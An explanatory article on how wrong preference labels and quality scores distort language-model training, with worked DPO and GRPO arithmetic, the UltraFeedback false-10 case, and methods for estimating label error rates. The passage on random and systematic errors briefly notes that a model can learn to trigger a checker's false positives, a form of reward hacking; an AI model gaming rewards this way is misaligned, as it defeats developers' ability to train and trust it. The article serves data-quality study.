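# Errors in Preference and Quality Scores: How They Harm Model Training and How Human Review Catches Them

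## How scores are used to train a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further on scored responses. An annotator assigns the scores. This is usually a person but can be another language model, called an LLM judge. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer. One common form of score is the quality score, a number rating how good a single response is. The other is the preference pair, which holds two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

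Some of these scores are wrong. Training has no independent way to check them, so a wrong score changes the model just as a correct one does. How it changes the model depends on the training method.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides this later training into three stages: imitation of good responses, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker scores each answer against a stored reference answer or a set of tests. The open model Tülu 3 went through all three, with about a million examples to imitate, about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. Several laboratories now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model, but the specialists still learn by imitation and reinforcement learning. Scores have four main uses in this training: selecting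 examples to imitate, training a reward model, providing data for direct preference optimization (DPO), and serving as the reward in RLVR.

The prompt "How many days does February 2100 have?" can illustrate all four. The correct answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Response A gives this answer and reason. Response B gives 29, "because 2100 divides by four". A careful annotator might score A at 9 out of 10 and B at 3.

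### Selecting examples to imitate

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce selected responses, and each training step makes their words more probable. The score only determines which responses go into the training data. In a common version called rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt (often 10 to 30, according to Lambert), a reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune on the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek used this method to help build a set of about 800,000 examples for its R1 model.

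Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. The responses to the first prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Keeping the best response to each prompt selects responses that score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best responses overall instead selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth.

Suppose the second response to the first prompt should score 0.3 but receives 0.95. It is then selected under both rules. Under the per-prompt rule it replaces the response that scored 0.7, and under the overall rule it replaces one of the two responses with that score, possibly one to an unrelated prompt. If it had wrongly received 0.6 instead, the selection would not have changed under either rule, because an error matters here only when it moves a response across the cut-off.

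Once a response passes the cut-off, the size of its score has no further effect, so a barely acceptable response counts as much as an excellent one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, compares the main methods by the coefficient that each puts on a response's update, and in supervised fine-tuning this coefficient is 1. Responses that miss the cut-off are not used in training. So if the annotator's 9 and 3 for the February question are swapped, training makes B more probable instead of A. Training doesn't directly make A less probable, but other responses, possibly including A, must lose the probability that B gains.

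### Training a reward model

A reward model is a language model with its output replaced by a single number, a predicted score for any response. Developers train it on preference pairs. The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response already has a much higher reward than the rejected one.

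Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is σ(1), or 0.73. If the pair is correctly labelled, with A as the winner, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the labels are swapped, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.73. The wrong label's gradient is 2.7 times as large as the correct label's, and at a gap of 3 it would be 20 times as large. The loss is steepest when the label conflicts with the model's prediction, as a wrong label does once the model has learned the right order.

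A single mislabelled pair rarely decides the result, because thousands of other pairs also adjust the same parameters. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs labelled by a language model, then compared those labels with human preferences. The reward model's score for the response labelled as better, minus its score for the other, tended to be small or negative when the label was wrong. A negative gap means the reward model ranked the two responses against the label it had trained on, and this happened often.

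One ranking mistake can also reverse several pairs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. An annotator who puts the best of four responses last reverses three of the six pairs.

The finished reward model then scores new responses as the language model writes them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. An error in the original pairs can therefore affect the scores of responses that no annotator read.

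### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They started from the reinforcement-learning goal just described, high reward minus a penalty of strength β for drift. The model that best meets this goal gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ · exp(r/β), where p₀ is the response's probability under the starting model (the "reference") and r is its reward. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the probabilities: r = β · log(p/p₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

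loss = −log σ( β · log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − β · log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) )

The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability, relative to the reference, faster than the rejected one does.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 whichever response the label prefers. If β = 0.5 and some training has made A twice as probable as under the reference and B half as probable, the implicit rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35, the gap is 0.69, and σ of the gap is two thirds. With the correct label, the loss is 0.41, and the update raises A's probability and lowers B's with a weight of one third. If the label is swapped, the loss is 1.10, and the update does the reverse with a weight of two thirds.

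Rafailov and colleagues include that weight deliberately. It grows when the model orders a pair wrongly, and in their experiments a version without it could make the model degenerate. But the weight also grows when the model orders a pair correctly and the annotator's label is wrong, because it depends only on how the model's ordering compares with the label.

DPO uses only the direction of a preference, not its size. When a dataset starts from quality scores, its makers have to convert them into pairs, for instance by matching the highest-scored response with a lower-scored one. Scores of 9 and 3 then produce the same preference as scores of 6 and 5. A two-point scoring mistake can easily reverse the order of 6 and 5, but it cannot reverse 9 and 3. Standard DPO gives close pairs no less influence, even though scoring errors are more likely to reverse them.

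### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term RLVR for training in which a verification function takes the place of the reward model. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the checker typically gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Many developers turn these rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath*. It computes an "advantage" for each response:

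advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The same reward can therefore have either effect, depending on the rewards the other responses in the group received.

Suppose the model answers the February question four times: "28", "twenty-eight", "29, not 28" and "29". The table gives each answer's advantage under correct scoring and under three scoring mistakes.

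| Scoring | "28" | "twenty-eight" | "29, not 28" | "29" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Checker accepts digits only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Checker accepts any mention of 28 or twenty-eight | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Dataset stores 29 as the reference answer | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The digits-only checker produces a false negative, a good response scored as bad. The checker that searches for any mention produces a false positive, a bad response scored as good. In both cases a single wrong reward changes the advantage of all four responses, since it shifts the mean and the standard deviation. The wrong reference answer does the most damage, reversing every update for the prompt, and it will do so again each time the prompt comes up. (A swapped preference pair resembles a false positive and a false negative together: the bad response goes up and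 the good one goes down.)

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A false positive can cause this when every other response in the group also got a 1. A false negative can produce an update where there should be none. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. If all 64 responses are correct and the checker rejects one, that response gets an advantage of −7.9 and each of the others gets +0.13. The −7.9 is so large because the calculation divides by a very small standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the rejected response would get −0.98.

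### Errors and disagreements

An annotator who prefers B on the February question has made a mistake. Lambert gives an example where neither choice would be a mistake. It compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and readers can prefer either for good reasons.

The word "noise" often covers at least four different things. An annotator can slip, by misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. An annotator can also have a systematic bias, which is a steady preference for something that should not count. Lambert's examples include length, formatting, flattery of the user, and the opening words of a response. Software can corrupt a correct judgement, as when a script writes the two responses into the wrong columns. These three are all errors. The fourth is disagreement between reasonable people, which is information about what people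 want.

Whether a score is wrong depends on what it was meant to measure. Suppose a response says February 2100 has 28 days "because 2100 does not divide by four". The answer is right, but the reason is false. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, observe that a reward of 1 for such a response is correct if the designer wants right final answers but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Similarly, the chosen response in a preference pair only has to be better than the rejected one, so the label can be correct even when both answers are wrong.

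Disagreement is common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of the pairs, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Both figures mix mistakes with defensible differences of opinion, so neither is an error rate.

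The training formulas do not distinguish mistaken votes from real disagreement either. If seven of ten annotators prefer one goldfish poem to another, the Bradley-Terry model fits their votes with a reward gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85, which fairly represents their split if they really disagree. Deleting the three minority votes to "clean" the data would make the vote unanimous, and no finite gap would then fit best, so training would keep pushing the two rewards apart. Deleting them would be right if they were mistakes, but the vote counts are the same in both cases.

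Annotators' reasons can help distinguish errors from legitimate disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) define an error as a label given for an invalid reason, and human label variation as different labels given for valid reasons. They tested the distinction on a simpler task than scoring responses, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, without knowing who had written them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these two rounds to estimate how hard each item is, how annotators differ from one another in stable ways, and how consistent each annotator is over time. The method is persuasive but laborious, as the 1,933 explanations required 7,732 further judgements.

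### Random and systematic errors

Errors also differ in whether a model can learn them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in RLVR. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the response is correct, but not on anything else about the prompt or response. Flipping one reward in ten at random would produce such errors. Systematic errors depend on what the prompt and response contain. For example, a checker might accept any number close to the right one, or any response with a certain keyword. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors can rise or fall because the model can learn to write responses that trigger or avoid them.

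The same division matters for preference pairs, because two datasets with the same 10% error rate can train a model differently. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 50 of 100 pairs, so length doesn't predict quality. If ten labels are flipped at random, on average five flips will favor the longer response and five the shorter. The longer response is still chosen in about 50 pairs, and length still predicts nothing. If all ten errors instead come from an annotator who favors long responses, the longer response is chosen in 60 pairs. A reward model that looked only at length would fit these labels by giving the longer response a bonus of log(60/40), about 0.4, which would teach the language model to be wordy.

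The cause of an error does not determine whether it is random or systematic. Slips are mostly random, but an annotator who stops reading carefully halfway through long responses will make slips that correlate with response length. A script that swaps columns in arbitrary rows causes random errors, while one that cuts off every response containing a table causes systematic ones. So someone repairing a dataset needs to know both where an error came from and what the affected responses have in common. Even many random flips can do little harm in some kinds of training, but a systematic false positive that the model can learn to trigger may ruin a training run even if it is rare at the start.

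## Tracing a wrong score to its source: the UltraFeedback dataset

A score usually goes through six stages before a model trains on it, and each stage can fail in a different way. Someone writes a rubric that defines what each number on the scale means. An annotator reads the response and judges it. If the annotator is a language model, a parser extracts the number from its output. Another program may average several ratings into one. For preference training, the dataset's makers convert the scores into pairs. At some point, a script also joins each score to its text.

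| Stage | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Nothing in the rubric covers a right answer with a false reason, so annotators improvise |
| Judgement | The annotator overlooks a wrong date in a fluent answer |
| Parsing | An LLM judge writes "1/10" and the parser keeps the last number, 10 |
| Averaging | Ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 1 average 3, the same as a response rated 3 on everything |
| Conversion to pairs | Two responses tie, and a script marks whichever comes first as chosen |
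| Joining to the text | An LLM judge skips one response, so each later rating lands on the wrong one |

Ties are common on short scales. In a check of 30 cases in *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models predict users' satisfaction with AI assistants, scoring the two responses separately on a scale from 1 to 4 produced a tie 60% of the time.

Ordinary code can cause joining errors. Argilla, a data-annotation company, published a parser for LLM judges that rate several responses at once. It splits the judge's output at each heading, ignores the response number in the heading, and assigns the ratings in order of appearance. If the judge discussed the second response first, the parser would swap two ratings without raising an error. It also cuts off the judge's explanation at the next colon, which can remove evidence that a reviewer would need later. Argilla's parser for single scores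 is safer because it accepts only a number at the start of the output and otherwise returns nothing, and a missing score is easier to notice than a wrong one.

Written explanations help identify the stage that caused an error. After a parsing error, the explanation fits the response but not the number. After a joining error, the explanation describes a different response. After an error of judgement, the explanation and the number agree, and only someone who reads the response can see that both are wrong. Averaging and conversion errors leave every individual rating intact, so they show only in the final preference.

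### How GPT-4 scored the responses

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a large preference dataset without human annotators. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four different models from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty, to make the responses more varied. This produced 255,864 responses.

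GPT-4 then scored every response in two passes. In the first, it received all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The rubric described every point on these scales, and GPT-4 had to justify each rating. In the second pass, it received one response at a time, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher, and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. The instructions for this score defined only the ends of the scale, with 1 as the worst and 10 as the best.

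So each response has two alternative measures of quality, the mean of its four ratings and its overall score. Even the more careful first pass produces ties. In an example from Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 rates four models' answers to a question about when to take vitamin D, giving them 3, 4, 5 and 5 for instruction-following.

A team at the AI company Hugging Face used the dataset to train Zephyr, a chat model with seven billion parameters. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe pairing the highest-scored response, labelled as chosen, with one of the other three, labelled as rejected. They picked the rejected response at random, rather than taking the lowest-scored one, to add variety and make the training task harder. The paper gives the highest mean score as the criterion for the chosen response. According to Argilla, however, the data they trained on used the overall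 score from the critiques, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the paired dataset in the same way. Someone who relied on *Zephyr* alone would therefore have looked for the fault in the wrong column.

### The scores of 10

In November 2023, staff at Argilla loaded the pairs into their annotation tool, sorted them by the score of the chosen response, and read the highest-scored pairs first. Many of the chosen responses were bad. When the staff displayed GPT-4's critiques beside the scores, they found harshly negative text next to a 10, the maximum score.

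An Argilla employee with the GitHub username dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses that should have had the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with 10, 8 or 7.5. dvsrepo went through a few hundred responses with a score of 10 and found that most were "totally useless" according to the critiques.

The issue doesn't identify the faulty code. One guess that fits all three numbers is that a script treated any score of 1 or less as a fraction of the maximum and multiplied it by ten, turning 1 into 10, 0.8 into 8 and 0.75 into 7.5. Such a rule would look harmless to a programmer who expected a mix of scales. It wouldn't change any score from 2 to 9, so the dataset's average score would barely change.

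Argilla's post about the work, *Introducing Notus*, mentions another clue in the data, which is that chosen responses with higher overall scores tended to come from less powerful models. The first-pass ratings did not show this pattern. When Cui and colleagues averaged them by model, the GPT models scored best on every aspect, and larger models generally beat smaller ones. A table of mean scores by model, restricted to the top scores, might have exposed the fault before anyone read a response.

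Reading all 64,000 top-scored responses was impractical, so dvsrepo proposed running a sentiment classifier, a small model that rates text as positive or negative, on the critique of each prompt's top-scored response. People would then review the responses that had a high score but a negative critique. Two days later, another contributor, plaguss, reported that about 1,800 responses had a score of 10 and a critique below 0.3 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 1. Plaguss thought most of them needed a new score. Among responses scored at least 8 but below 10, even those with extremely negative critiques seemed mostly acceptable. That is plausible, since GPT-4 had been prompted to describe weaknesses and suggest improvements whatever the quality of the response.

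The classifier also made mistakes. It gave a sentiment of 0.99 to a critique complaining that the response had ignored the instruction and contained no output, but 0.0002 to another critique with much the same complaint. A cut-off on sentiment would therefore have missed some faulty scores. dvsrepo doubted early on that the classifier was reliable.

The problem lay at the top of the scale. Across nearly all prompts, higher scores went with more positive critiques (a correlation of 0.35). Among the roughly 10,000 prompts with the highest top scores, the correlation was −0.60, so higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

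### Why picking the top score concentrates errors

Two thousand faulty scores affect 0.8% of UltraFeedback's responses. But a response with a false 10 will nearly always have the highest score of the four for its prompt, so the conversion rule makes it the chosen response. If each faulty response belongs to a different prompt, about 3% of the pairs are affected. If the rule had drawn two of the four responses at random and marked the higher-scored one as chosen, half of the faulty responses would never have entered a pair.

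The direction of the error also affects how many pairs are reversed. Suppose the fault had turned 2,000 scores of 10 into scores of 1. For each of those prompts, the second-best response would become the chosen one. The pair would be reversed only if the random draw picked the true best response as the rejected one, which happens one time in three. That makes about 670 reversed pairs instead of about 2,000.

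The pairs that the actual fault mislabeled are also unusually bad. GPT-4 had rated the chosen response as close to worthless, so almost any other response was better. A model in training will often rank such a pair correctly, so DPO gives the wrong label extra weight.

Some evidence suggests that the preference labels in UltraFeedback matter more than the quality of the responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) split the dataset by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, rebuilt the pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups, and trained a model on each group. Overall performance barely differed. A good label seems to be about as useful on two mediocre responses as on two strong ones, which suggests that reviewers should check the labels first.

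Selecting top scores concentrates errors even when nobody has made a programming mistake. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scored response appears to be 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 above average. How much of that is real depends on the share of the variance that comes from quality:

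real advantage = apparent advantage × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

When the variances are equal, half of the selected response's apparent advantage is real. Its true quality is 0.73 above average, and the other 0.73 is error. The errors average zero over all the responses, but selection favors responses with positive errors. If the errors were half as large, with a standard deviation of 0.5, four fifths of the apparent advantage would be real.

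Selection is still worthwhile here, because 0.73 is much better than a random pick, though short of the 1.03 that perfect scores would give. Adding candidates raises both the real quality of the top response and the error in its score. The best-scored of 16 responses appears to be 2.50 above average but is really 1.25 above. For 30 responses, the figures are 2.89 and 1.44. A developer who keeps the best-scored of 30 responses to each prompt gets better responses than with four, but each kept score contains about twice as much error.

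With normally distributed errors, as in this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. This isn't true when a few errors are enormous. In UltraFeedback, a response scored 10 was probably worse than one scored 9, so a stricter cut-off would have produced a worse dataset.

### Filtering examples to imitate

The same arithmetic applies when developers keep only high-scored responses for a model to imitate. Tunstall and colleagues ran a relevant test on UltraFeedback. They first trained a model to imitate responses from another dataset, UltraChat. It scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and won 85.65% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Training it further to imitate the top-scored UltraFeedback responses lowered these results to 6.19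 and 78.54%. Training the UltraChat-trained model with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs instead raised them to 7.00 and 86.07%.

They concluded that the extra imitation made no difference, but their own AlpacaEval score dropped by seven points, several times the standard error. The false 10s, about 3% of the responses imitated, may have contributed to the drop. A more ordinary explanation is that the best of four responses from a mixed pool is often still not very good. DPO can use such a response as long as the rejected one is worse, whereas imitation trains the model to copy it.

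More recent experiments show that a filter can also do harm when the individual scores are reasonable. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) started from Tulu and SmolTalk, two public collections of examples for models to imitate, and kept mainly those with the highest ratings for prompt quality and high reward scores for the response. Models trained on the resulting 80,000 examples did better on reasoning and common-sense tests than models trained on 100,000 examples sampled from either collection. They tended to lag on coding, and the paper's explanation is that strict filtering had removed examples they needed for coding and for following instructions. If a scorer rates one kind of task slightly lower than another, the filter will remove more examples of that task, even if the scorer ranks the responses within each task perfectly.

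Automatic scores add a further risk because they often measure something only loosely related to quality. *T-SHIRT* (2025) examined the popular instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score and constructed an example that scores high even though none of its individual words is informative for training. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) estimates how often an LLM judge confuses each rating with each of the others and adjusts the ratings before separating high from low, though the adjusted ratings are still estimates.

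A direct way to test a score is to train separate models on low-scoring and high-scoring examples. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) did this for several simple measures. For each measure, they divided examples into low, middle and high groups with about the same amount of text and fine-tuned a model on each group. The best predictor of a useful example was its response ratio, roughly the share of the text that belongs to the answer rather than the instruction. It did better than several measures more commonly used as signs of quality. The procedure requires a few small training runs. Applying it to UltraFeedback's overall score, with a separate group for the 10s, would probably have shown that something was wrong.

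### Notus against Zephyr

Argilla did not wait for a corrected overall score. Its staff rebuilt the pairs from the mean of the four first-pass ratings, excluded ties, and trained a new model, Notus, from the same starting point as Zephyr. They published these results:

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
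| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA, one of the seven | 57.45 | 54.37 |

The comparison can't establish that removing 2,000 bad scores helped, partly because the differences are small. Notus leads Zephyr by 0.82 on AlpacaEval, less than the standard error of 1.03 that Tunstall and colleagues give for Zephyr's result, and is slightly behind on MT-Bench.

The larger problem is that Argilla changed much more than the faulty scores. Switching from the overall score to the mean rating changed the chosen response for around 30,000 of about 63,000 prompts. The fault can explain at most 2,000 of those changes. The rest occurred because GPT-4's overall scores and mean ratings often ranked different responses highest. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* says it was still unclear which score would work better once the fault was repaired. It also says the Hugging Face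 team ran an extra experiment to check the new pairs, but gives no figures.

Evidence from Cui and colleagues slightly favors the mean rating. They trained two otherwise identical reward models, one on each score, and tested how often each agreed with human preferences. On average, the mean-rating model agreed 71.0% of the time and the overall-score model 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one dataset, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate aspects are easier to judge precisely, and that GPT-4 may apply a more consistent standard when it sees all four responses together. If they trained on the uncorrected overall scores, the false 10s would be a third reason for the gap.

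The choice of response pairs can greatly affect results even without a scoring fault. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generated new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts and compared several rules for pairing them. With UltraFeedback's own rule, the trained model's mean score on four benchmarks rose by 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MaxMin rule, which pairs the best response with the worst, raised it by 0.111. Nearly all of the extra gain came on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, while scores for mathematics and instruction-following were slightly lower. Because pairing alone can have effects this large, a difference of less than one percentage point between Notus and Zephyr is very weak evidence about the fault.

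Leaked test questions also complicate the academic average. Cui and colleagues included every prompt from TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback, so both Zephyr and Notus had trained on questions from one of the seven academic tests. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Without it, Zephyr averages 51.27 and Notus 52.65, and the gap grows from 0.74 to 1.38. The leak seems to have hidden part of Notus's advantage, but it is still unclear whether that advantage comes from the repaired scores or the new scoring method. Argilla's list of releases, *preference datasets for dpo*, includes a later version without the TruthfulQA prompts.

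To isolate the fault's effect, someone would have to keep the overall score, correct only the 2,000 or so false values, leave every other pair unchanged, and train on both the original and corrected versions several times with different random seeds. Because the fault affects 3% of the pairs, the difference might well be too small to detect on these benchmarks.

UltraFeedback is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained on a version with 61,100 pairs. *MAPES* (2026), which trains models to balance several values, removed pairs with missing ratings, pairs in which the chosen response had a lower rating than the rejected one, and very long texts. This left 36,000 of 55,000 pairs. The reduction combines all three reasons, so it isn't a count of errors. Anyone who reuses the dataset should check which version they have and which score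 decided the pairs.

### One verdict from several ratings

Using the mean rating avoids the false 10s but treats all four aspects as interchangeable. A confident fabrication rated 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 1 for truthfulness and 1 for honesty has a mean of 3, slightly below the 3.25 of an honest but dull response rated 4, 3, 3 and 3. If the fabrication's honesty rating were 3, its mean would be 3.5 and it would rank higher. Neither result involves a mistake, but whoever chose equal weights decided how much helpfulness can make up for a falsehood, and the finished pair doesn't record that decision.

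*Helpful or Safe* (2026) looked for such a hidden decision between helpfulness and safety by rescoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the label in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases, close to the roughly 75% that *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found with a different reward model. A reward model trained on safety data agreed in only 45.2% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper interprets the labels as expressing one particular balance between helpfulness and safety, not quality in general.

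The result shows fairly clearly that the labels are a poor guide to safety. They may also actively favor less safe responses, but the evidence for that is weak. Agreement of 45.2% means 226 pairs out of 500, only 24 fewer than expected by chance. Cui and colleagues also deliberately added no safety-oriented conversations, so in many pairs neither response is likely to be dangerous, and a safety scorer has little basis for choosing between them.

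Keeping the four ratings separate would not have solved this, because safety was never one of them. The omission is in the rubric, the first stage, so correcting the parsing or averaging later cannot fix it. A developer who wants safe responses has to score the data again for safety, and should probably keep the new labels separate from the old ones. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and the models trained for both often did worse than those trained for only one.

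## Estimating how many scores are wrong

Argilla's staff found the false 10s by reading the highest-scored responses first. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't reliably measure the overall error rate, because errors may be much more or less common at the top of the scale than elsewhere. To estimate how many scores in a whole dataset are wrong, people have to check a random sample.

### Checking a random sample

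Suppose a dataset contains 60,000 preference pairs. Someone picks 200 with a random-number generator, because the first 200 rows may all come from one source. Two reviewers read each pair, with the responses in random order, and decide which response is better. They don't see the stored label or each other's answers, which could sway them. The reviewers then discuss any pairs they disagree on, or pass them to a third person, and compare the final answers with the stored labels.

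In some pairs, both choices are defensible. It is better to record these as having no clear winner, because forcing reviewers to choose would make some labels count as errors arbitrarily. If reviewers check 200 labels, confirm 164, reject 12 and find no clear winner for 24, the estimated error rate is 6%, and another 12% of the labels are neither right nor wrong.

For quality scores, the reviewers also need a rule for how far off a score must be to count as wrong. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. Their ratings matched 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time, so the disagreement rate is 44% if any difference counts and 5% if one-point differences are allowed. The right tolerance depends on how training will use the scores. A one-point error matters if it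 moves a response across a cut-off or reverses the order of two responses being compared.

The same experiment shows why one reviewer isn't enough. The students were checking an LLM judge's ratings, which exactly matched one student's 80% of the time and the other's 62% of the time. With only one student, the researchers could have estimated the judge's error rate at 20% or 38%, depending on which one they chose.

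### What agreement between reviewers shows

Before settling their differences, the two reviewers of the 200 pairs might have answered like this:

| | Reviewer 2 prefers the first response | Reviewer 2 prefers the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 prefers the first response | 90 | 20 |
| Reviewer 1 prefers the second response | 20 | 70 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they gave the same answer, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each reviewer preferred the first response 55% of the time, so if they had chosen independently at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

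kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ sharply when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers mark 200 responses as acceptable or unacceptable. Each rejects seven, with only two in common. Their raw agreement is 95%, but kappa is only 0.26, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance. On a popular scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how the makers of text datasets control quality, warns that such boundaries are arbitrary.

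High agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had GPT-4 judge answers to the opening questions of MT-Bench both by comparing two answers directly and by scoring each one separately. Leaving out ties, the two methods picked the same winner 97% of the time, but GPT-4 agreed with a person only 85% of the time. Two verdicts from one model share that model's biases, and people can share biases too. If both reviewers are drawn to long responses, they will agree on some wrong answers and never discuss those pairs. It helps to have a subject expert check a few of the pairs on which the reviewers agreed.

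Low agreement doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, either. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models that wrote the two answers were about equally strong, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger. Much of the disagreement therefore came from pairs of answers that were close in quality. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Some of the choices they were willing to change were presumably slips, but people can also give up a good choice after reading a fluent explanation.

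Two reviewers' disagreement rate differs from their error rate, even if every disagreement comes from a mistake. Suppose each reviewer independently errs on a share e of the pairs. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), so a 20% disagreement rate corresponds to an error rate of about 11% for each reviewer. The true error rate would be higher if the reviewers shared some errors, and lower if some disagreements were legitimate differences of opinion.

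### How many examples to read

If reviewers find no errors in 100 examples, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. At a true rate p, the chance of drawing 100 correct examples is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of examples, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 examples with no errors.

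With 12 errors in a sample of 200, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 3.1% to 10.2%, or about 1,900 to 6,100 wrong labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs. The lower end is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain 12 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of interval because the simpler textbook formula works badly when errors are rare. If a sample of 100 has no errors, for example, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the whole dataset were certain to have no errors.

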